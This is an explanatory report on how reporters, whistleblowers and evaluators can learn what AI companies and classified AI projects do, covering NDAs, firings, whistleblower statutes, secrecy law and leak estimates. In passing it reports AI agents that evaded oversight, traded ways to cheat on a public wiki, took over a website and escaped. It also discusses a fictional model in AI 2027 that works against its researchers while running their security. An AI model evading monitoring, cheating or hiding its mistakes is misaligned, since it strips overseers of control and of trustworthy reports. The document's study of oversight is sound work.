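| Tests of the public product | The *Journal*'s conversations with Meta's chatbots | Other people can repeat them | They reveal nothing directly about unreleased models |
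| Traces on the open web | The edits on DseWiki | Nobody has to leak anything | Agents seldom leave such clear ones |

Reporters who read court files can get material that few employees would dare to copy. In June 2025, a ruling in a suit that authors brought against Anthropic showed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. Later that year, Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, had to testify in Elon Musk's suit against the company. He described a 52-page memo in which he had accused the chief executive, Sam Altman, of a consistent pattern of lying. The memo dated from 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman. Reporters had spent two years trying to find out why.

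Former employees can also reach the public without a reporter. Researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years and warned about the power of AI in posts that 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the speaker of the New York City Council then asked him to testify alongside representatives of AI companies. An insider's warning gets attention, but to judge whether it is justified, readers still need the kind of evidence that confidentiality agreements cover.

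### Shares in exchange for silence

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Until that year, those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and believed he was giving up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

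Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Piper then published company documents that contained such provisions and Altman's signature. Within days OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises not to criticize it, though they still had to keep its confidential information secret.

The case was unusual because a source who had refused to sign could describe the agreement openly, and because the documents contradicted the company's first explanation. Most people who had signed could not safely say even that they were under an agreement, so for years an outsider might have mistaken their silence for satisfaction. In July 2024 whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investments, that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from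 reporting to regulators.

### Firings and lawsuits

OpenAI can still fire people for sharing information. In the fall of 2026 it fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. The company has not publicly accused them of talking to reporters.

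*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) includes accounts from both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, but that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that the company's statements about the firings would discourage others from raising safety concerns.

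An outsider cannot say who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. According to a *Bloomberg* report cited by Nolan, some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to guard. But OpenAI did not publicly explain what the researchers had done wrong, so other employees cannot tell how much they may say to an evaluator. The cautious ones will say less, and the evaluator will have less to publish.

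In April 2024, OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had only sent a planning document to three outside researchers for comment, after removing sensitive material. He had earlier sent the board a memo about weak security, a complaint much like the one Reuters reported in 2026. OpenAI denied firing him over the memo. In early 2025, Meta fired about twenty employees for leaking.

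Companies can search their own records to identify reporters' sources, as the government does. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Investigators could evidently reconstruct his searches, and an employer could do the same with an employee who had searched for documents to give a reporter.

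Alfozan was not a press source, and his case is unusual because it is criminal. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime, but prosecutors have mainly used the law against people who took secrets to a competitor or a foreign country. Most companies that go to court file civil suits, which also usually involve competitors. In August 2025 Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI.

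In 2004 Apple filed a trade secret suit against the unknown people who had told news websites about an unreleased audio device. To identify them, it sought the emails of one site's publisher from his email provider. A California appeals court blocked the request in 2006, holding that the state's shield law covered the websites and that a federal privacy law barred the provider from handing over the messages. Reporters who cover AI companies in California therefore have better protection in state court than James Risen had in federal court.

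### Whistleblower laws for AI company staff

No whistleblower law clearly protects an employee who takes an AI company's secrets to a reporter. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said publicly after the OpenAI firings that California's protections cover disclosures to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups, and thought there probably should not be one.

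The main statute written for AI companies is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models may not punish a covered employee for reporting one of two things:

- that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident; or
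- that the company has broken the act.

The act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company and send them monthly updates. Others must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which applies only if they reasonably believe the company has broken a law.

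OpenAI could not lawfully punish the two employees for emailing its executives about monitoring if managing such risks was part of their job and they had good reason to fear a catastrophe. But it could have fired them for showing the same emails to *The New York Times*.

Securities law covers more companies but a narrower subject. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can receive 10 to 30 percent of them. An employee of an AI company could report it to the SEC under this rule if it had lied to investors about its safety tests, but not merely because the tests were poor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of public companies who report fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. In 2011 the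 federal appeals court for the western states ruled that this protection did not cover two Boeing auditors who had gone to a Seattle newspaper.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. The bill would protect employees and contractors who tell regulators, Congress or their employer about dangers to public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. It would not protect disclosures to the press. Companies could not make workers sign away these protections. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025.

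A fair argument for this limit is that a regulator can examine a trade secret without publishing it, and a company cannot easily tell an honest whistleblower from someone helping a competitor. But this assumes that the regulator can act. Nolan found no American law that required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but its definition of such incidents mostly requires death, injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An official might have told an employee who reported the wiki that OpenAI had done nothing illegal. The Reuters story led OpenAI to admit the incident within days.

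### What reporters did not find

OpenAI itself disclosed some of the most important facts of 2026. It disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July. Around the end of September it alerted more than 100 organizations to misaligned activity by its agents, including a second attack on the Australian government. In its report on Astra, a model it released in September, OpenAI said the model's written reasoning had become much less useful for spotting misbehavior, a change that only people who could test the model from inside were likely to notice.

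These disclosures do not show that voluntary reporting is enough. Stan argues that OpenAI has published categories of risk, such as models that evade oversight, while withholding specific cases. A reader of the Astra report would have learned that such behavior was possible, but not that agents had spent two months practicing it on a German website.

The public also knows less about OpenAI's competitors. In their letters, the House Democrats asked Anthropic about escaped agents as well, but most of the detailed investigations here concern OpenAI. It may have had more problems, or just more employees willing to talk. Reporters depend on sources, so a company with loyal staff can look safer than it is.

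Outsiders know least about a company's unreleased models because they cannot test them, and evaluators see them only on the company's terms. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI admitted METR and another group, Redwood Research, for six days, and critics complained that METR had too little time and access. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators check its safety practices and assess its models. California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission have also opened investigations. Both can demand documents, which reporters cannot do, but they need not publish them.

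Outsiders got a rare view of agents that OpenAI was still testing, because the agents happened to use a public wiki. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents used one of OpenAI's own file-sharing services as their message board, which Von Arx and Byrd could not have found.

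## How far reporting could reach a classified AI effort

At the end of 2026, commercial AI models run on the US military's classified networks, and the Pentagon has been planning to let companies train models on classified data. A single government project to build the most advanced AI is still a proposal. Reporters have learned which companies supply the models and some of what their contracts require, but they know very little about how the models behave in classified work.

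### From rented models to a government project

In 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a Top Secret network, cut off from the internet, for US intelligence agencies. Anthropic's Claude reached the military's classified systems through Palantir, a data analytics company. In early 2026 Anthropic insisted on contract terms that barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon began replacing Claude. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) lists the companies that agreed to put their AI on Secret and Top Secret networks, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Claude.

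A reporter's chances depend on which of three arrangements the secret work follows:

- Secret use: an agency runs a copy of a commercial model on a classified network. The company sells much the same model to the public, and only the agency's use of it is secret.
- Classified development: a cleared team at a company trains or adapts a model that the public never sees.
- A government project: officials direct the development of advanced AI themselves, whether the researchers are civil servants or contractors.

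Secret use of AI is already routine, and the Pentagon's training plan would make some of its development classified too. According to The Decoder, companies would train models on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, and their staff would need clearances to see it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports that the work would take place in a data center approved for classified projects. A model trained on secrets may reveal them in its output, so officials would have good reason to classify the model too.

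The best-known proposal for a government project came in 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, works out how to run such a project safely but takes no position on whether to have one. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the government to take over for a different reason, objecting to leaving such a dangerous technology to a few very rich men. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are leading AI policy astray.

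### The channels compared

| Channel | Secret use | Classified development | Government project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current staff | Narrows: engineers can discuss the model, but few see what the agency does with it | Narrows: people who know the work risk prison, but uncleared colleagues may notice it | Nearly closes: almost everyone who knows has a clearance |
| Former staff | Narrows: they can describe the product but seldom its secret use | Nearly closes: their promise of secrecy outlasts the job | Nearly closes, because the same promise binds them |
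| Internal documents | Open for the company's rules and tests, closed for the agency's | Nearly closes: classified networks record who opens and prints files | Nearly closes, because the network keeps the same records |
| Lawsuits | Open: contract disputes put some terms on record | Narrows: the government can keep secrets out of evidence | Nearly closes: few outsiders would know enough to sue |
| Securities filings | Open, with little about the secret work | Narrows: income may appear without its purpose | Closes, except for filings by suppliers |
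| Company safety reports | Open for the public version | Narrows: the company can omit the secret model | Closes unless officials choose to publish |
| Outside evaluators | Open for the public version | Narrows: they need clearances and permission to publish | Narrows in the same way, and only if officials invite them |
| Tests of the product | Open, though the agency's copy may behave differently | Closes unless a similar model is on sale | Closes |
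| Traces on the open web | Narrows: secure networks have no internet connection | Nearly closes, unless a model gets out | Nearly closes, unless a model gets out |
| Government records | Narrows: a lawsuit can force out censored contracts | Narrows further: officials can withhold most of the contract | Nearly closes: officials may refuse to confirm that records exist |
| Congress | Open for questions about the company | Narrows: committees hear the evidence in secret | Narrows: perhaps only a few members hear it |
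| Physical and financial traces | Narrows: the work may fit in existing data centers | Narrows: it looks like the company's other work | Open: a project on this scale is hard to hide |

Secret use of AI has leaked quickly because many officials know about it. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) cites two anonymous people who said American forces were using Anthropic's technology in the war with Iran. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the military used the technology to help identify targets.

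The company's staff may be unable to say more than that. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) recalls that when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether his company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A reporter with sources throughout Anthropic might still not have found anyone who could answer. Companies have the same difficulty checking whether the military keeps to agreed limits. A source told Axios, in *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), that oversight after deployment was part of "the whole game".

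Engineers on a classified AI project would be excellent sources for reporters because they know how the model is supposed to behave and can watch what it does. OpenAI's contract of February 27, 2026, for example, lets the company place its own engineers with military commands to help staff use the system. But engineers who signed a secrecy agreement to get that access could go to prison for telling reporters what they learned.

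Clearances also make staff protests harder to organize, because employees can't object to work they don't know about. In 2018 Google's employees learned that the company was helping the military analyze drone footage, and their protests led it to leave the project.

Reporters can still get some information from public records. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents. They showed that the companies had agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models' likely risks, and that the Pentagon could share plans and test data with them. But officials blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract, the part most likely to explain who checks the model.

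In one released document, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom decline a military request. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that a government lawyer confirmed this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI said the page was a draft and that it had rejected the clause. The reporter had asked for final contracts only, and nothing on the page marked it as a draft. OpenAI may well be right, but readers cannot check without the final text, much of which is secret.

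Safety rules are also becoming less public. In August 2026, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) noted that the White House was not publishing its framework for evaluating advanced AI. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc" that month. If the tests are secret, outsiders cannot judge what passing them means.

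### Power lines and building permits

Advanced AI needs a great deal of electricity, which is hard to hide. Nvidia's H100 chip, which AI companies bought in large numbers, draws up to 700 watts, and the surrounding servers and cooling roughly double that. A site with 100,000 of these chips would need about 140 megawatts, about as much as 115,000 average American homes.

A large AI data center needs a substation, cooling equipment and usually permits. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial photographs of xAI's data center in Memphis that showed 35 gas turbines, more than twice the 15 in the company's permit application. The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to estimate the computing power of large data centers. A secret project on a military base might avoid local permits, but the base would still need power, and satellites could photograph the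 construction.

Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a proposed agreement between the United States and China, say that about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare to one another. This concentration is encouraging for reporters, though they have no right to inspect the buildings. The proposal's researchers disagreed about secret projects, and *Additional research for Plan A* describes their "substantial uncertainty" on the subject.

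Other traces are weaker:

- Chip purchases can reveal the scale of a project, but an agency can rent chips from a cloud company, and the sale then looks like any other.
- The government publishes the total intelligence budget each year but little about what the money buys, and it can hide a project in other accounts, as the Army did with the atomic bomb.
- Job advertisements that ask AI researchers for a Top Secret clearance show that someone is hiring, and sometimes where.
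- A well-known researcher who stops publishing may have joined a secret project, as Georgy Flyorov guessed about American physicists in 1942. Companies already keep much of their best AI research to themselves, so silence now reveals less.

These methods work best on a large new government project. They may entirely miss secret use of a model, because running one for a few thousand analysts takes far less computing power than training it. They also cannot distinguish a company's classified development from the commercial work in the same buildings.

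Above all, none of them can show how a model behaves. The power bill would be the same whether a model followed its instructions or disabled its monitoring. When *Wired* described the NSA's new data center in Utah in March 2012, readers learned that it would cost about $2 billion and use 65 megawatts, and they could infer that the agency meant to store an enormous amount of data. But nobody could tell from the building that a secret court had let the agency collect the records of most Americans' phone calls, which Edward Snowden's documents proved fifteen months later.

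### Two stories moved behind a clearance

Suppose the Meta chatbot rules that Reuters obtained had instead been a rulebook, classified Secret, for a military AI assistant. The rulebook sets out when the assistant may recommend a target without disclosing its uncertainty. Daniel, a cleared engineer at the company that built the assistant, thinks one rule is reckless, so he prints the page and gives it to a reporter.

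The network has a record of everyone who printed the file. Prosecutors could charge Daniel under subsection (d) of section 793, and most defendants in similar cases have received sentences of one to five years.

Read literally, subsection (e) covers the reporter too, but she is more likely to receive a subpoena or lose her devices in a search, as Hannah Natanson did, than to be prosecuted. The government would probably not get an order blocking publication, since a rulebook is unlikely to cause the immediate harm that Justice Stewart required in 1971.

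The story would probably appear, without any details the editors considered dangerous. But it might have little effect. Meta removed the worst passages from its rules, but the Pentagon could decline to comment and keep its own. Nobody outside could test the assistant to see whether it had changed.

If the OpenAI agents that used a German wiki to swap ways to cheat had belonged to a classified program on a network with no internet connection, they would have used an internal file server instead, and no outsider would have seen their exchanges. Reporters would have learned of them only if an insider had taken the risk that Daniel took.

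If the agents had reached the wiki anyway, the two researchers could still have found the edits. They would have faced little legal risk, because they had not promised secrecy and the pages were public. But they might have had trouble working out whose agents these were. OpenAI's staff gave themselves away by visiting the site, and insiders then confirmed the story to Reuters. A careful agency would hide its visits, and its insiders would be committing a crime if they revealed classified details. The press would probably report that unidentified AI agents had taken over a website. The agency would refuse to comment, and readers might reasonably blame a company or a foreign government.

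### The law on technical AI secrets

AI has no equivalent of Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets, so a new way to train a model is not secret by law merely because it is powerful. A model trained on weapons data could still contain Restricted Data, and one that worked out part of a bomb design by itself might create some.

Officials could still bring a company's research under secrecy rules by contract. The executive order on classification covers information produced for the government, and a classified contract comes with instructions on what to keep secret. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Production Act may let the president force companies to accept defense contracts, and perhaps direct the supply of computing power to a government project. Lawyers dispute how broad these powers are. If the powers are broad enough, officials could classify much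 of the country's new AI research without asking Congress for a secrecy law.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office order private patent applicants to keep their inventions secret when a defense agency finds that publication would harm national security. The order lasts up to a year, officials can renew it, and disobeying it carries up to two years in prison. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, received an order covering an encryption device from research supported by the National Science Foundation. The government withdrew it within months after he and his university protested. An AI company can avoid the act by not applying for a patent, and companies usually prefer to keep their best methods as trade secrets.

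Export controls restrict sending some technology abroad, and showing it to a foreign colleague in California can count as an export. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to the weights of the most powerful closed AI models, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in May, before companies had to comply. The regulations mostly exclude published information, so they would be hard to use against a newspaper. In 1999 a federal appeals panel found that licensing rules for encryption code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing took place.

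To stop an article on AI methods, the government would therefore have to meet the standard of the Pentagon Papers case without the kind of statute it used against *The Progressive*. Robert Warren, the judge in the *Progressive* case, thought he could have banned the hydrogen bomb article even without that statute, and another judge might agree if the danger seemed great enough. Congress could also pass a similar statute for AI. The commission that proposed a new Manhattan Project asked for funding, long contracts and priority access to supplies, but not for a new category of secrets.

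### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government first and consulted officials on "what to disclose and when".

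Three days earlier, on December 2, three federal bodies had announced discoveries by unnamed American companies and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The same day, one of the three, the NSA, issued a separate notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

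Reporters learned a little more within days, when the companies identified themselves and said that the government's newer encryption standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no disaster was imminent. By December 6 the companies had still not named the affected algorithms, so bitcoin holders, for example, could not tell from the statement whether the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures was safe.

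Four months earlier, one of the companies had been much more open. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Publishing the findings was safe because neither threatened a system in use, and it let others check the work. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, the HAWK attack was very easy to verify because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the keys. In December, outsiders had to trust the companies and governments about both the weakness and the danger.

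The companies had good reason to withhold the December findings, because an attacker who knew the method might use it before banks and hospitals replaced their encryption. The need for secrecy is also temporary, since the danger shrinks as people switch to newer standards. Both companies plan to switch their own systems by the middle of 2027.

The secret may not last that long. Chuck Hansen worked on the hydrogen bomb in 1979 knowing that another amateur had already succeeded, and mathematicians everywhere now similarly know that there is something to find. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs."

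A reporter's legal risk would depend on where the information came from. An employee who revealed the method might break a contract and perhaps trade secrets law, but the companies have not said their own research is classified. A classified NSA report on the same weakness would be far riskier to print, because section 798 explicitly covers publishing classified information about codes.

Officials told the public about these weaknesses because they needed people to replace the internet's encryption, which can't be done in secret. If a classified model were hiding its mistakes from its operators, officials could try to fix it without telling anyone, so they would have much less reason to announce the problem.

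### The whistleblower in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast from April 2025, a leak to the press changes the course of a secret project. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast, had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement the year before.

An invented company, OpenBrain, builds a series of AI systems and keeps the best ones to itself. Its contract with the Defense Department soon requires security clearances. Most employees get them, but the company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect politics, and those who sympathize with AI safety, for fear of leaks. The government later wiretaps the staff. In September 2027 researchers find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is working against them and circulate a memo. The next month a whistleblower gives the memo to *The New York Times*.

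Before the leak, the public has never heard of Agent-4. Congress then issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House puts officials on a committee that oversees the company. The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story splits into two endings, one where the project races on and one where it slows down, so the leak gives more people a say but does not settle the outcome.

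The political reaction seems believable, but the memo's leak is harder to believe because the company has already removed the likeliest whistleblowers and the government has started wiretapping the others. Agent-4, the system under suspicion, also runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it would be well placed to catch anyone copying evidence against it.

Automation also reduces the number of possible sources. By the time of the leak, AI does most of OpenBrain's research, and losing staff barely slows the work. A real project might need far fewer people than the Manhattan Project did.

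### A leak estimate for 2,000 people

Suppose that 2,000 people understand what a secret AI project is doing, and that 100 of them know its main model has repeatedly evaded its monitoring. The formula for leaks, in its simple form, gives the chance that at least one person exposes each secret within three years:

| Yearly chance that any one person exposes the secret | The project (2,000 people) | The safety failure (100 people) |
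|---|---|---|
| 4.09 in a million, the lowest rate Grimes calculated | 2% | 0.1% |
| 100 in a million, a guess based on AI companies | 45% | 3% |
| 245 in a million, his rate for the FBI case | 77% | 7% |

The middle rate starts from the five people who told Reuters about OpenAI's security lapses. If all five were insiders, the company had about 5,000 employees and five people talked each year, the rate would be 1,000 in a million. The middle rate is a tenth of that, on the assumption that the threat of prison would stop nine out of ten of them. Each of these numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of several, but the middle rate seems more realistic than Grimes's lowest rate because AI researchers have been unusually willing to talk.

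On that estimate, the chance of a leak about the project is just under 50 percent, not counting what satellites and permits might reveal. The safety failure would probably stay hidden, with only a 3 percent chance of leaking. That figure could be too low, because people who know of a danger may be more willing to talk than their colleagues. But even if they were ten times as likely to talk, the chance would be only about 26 percent.

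### What a project could safely publish

The case for secrecy is strong when a short idea could let a rival catch up. In the scenario *AI 2027*, many of OpenBrain's best methods are simple enough to pass on in conversation. A newspaper could print one in a paragraph, and nobody could make it secret again. Foreign governments are already trying to steal such secrets, and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes companies recruiting former intelligence officers to stop them. If a project wanted to use its lead to slow down and make its system safer, a leak could leave it without enough time to do so.

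A safety failure can also be a military secret. If a model used to defend a network fails to detect one kind of attack, an enemy can learn how to get in from a truthful article about the flaw.

But officials have used this argument to hide their own negligence. In 1948 a B-29 bomber testing secret equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to show the accident report even to the judge, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed almost nothing about the equipment.

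Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards inside a secret project, including a board of technical experts that could stop dangerous work and a dissent channel in which a representative speaks for an anonymous employee. Most of her safeguards would help even if no reporter ever heard of the project, but they would depend on officials listening. She notes that nobody has tested whether whistleblower laws protect people who use such channels. Contractors must also show a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to do when experts disagree about what a model might do next.

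In *AI 2040*, which shares some authors with *AI 2027*, Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose that the United States and China agree to slow down and make all AI research public, so that each can check what the other is doing. They accept that dozens of companies would then catch up with the leaders. That tradeoff is reasonable if both governments keep the agreement, but without an agreement, publishing everything would mostly help whoever is behind and least careful.

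A project could let the public learn whether its models are safe while keeping its weights, training methods and unrepaired flaws secret. It could report how often a model disobeyed, hid a mistake or tried to escape. A few of those results would help an enemy and would have to be published later. Independent evaluators with clearances could decide which ones, as long as the project's leaders could not overrule them. If the evaluators may report only to those leaders, the public will have to rely on someone like Daniel who is willing to go to prison for leaking the results.
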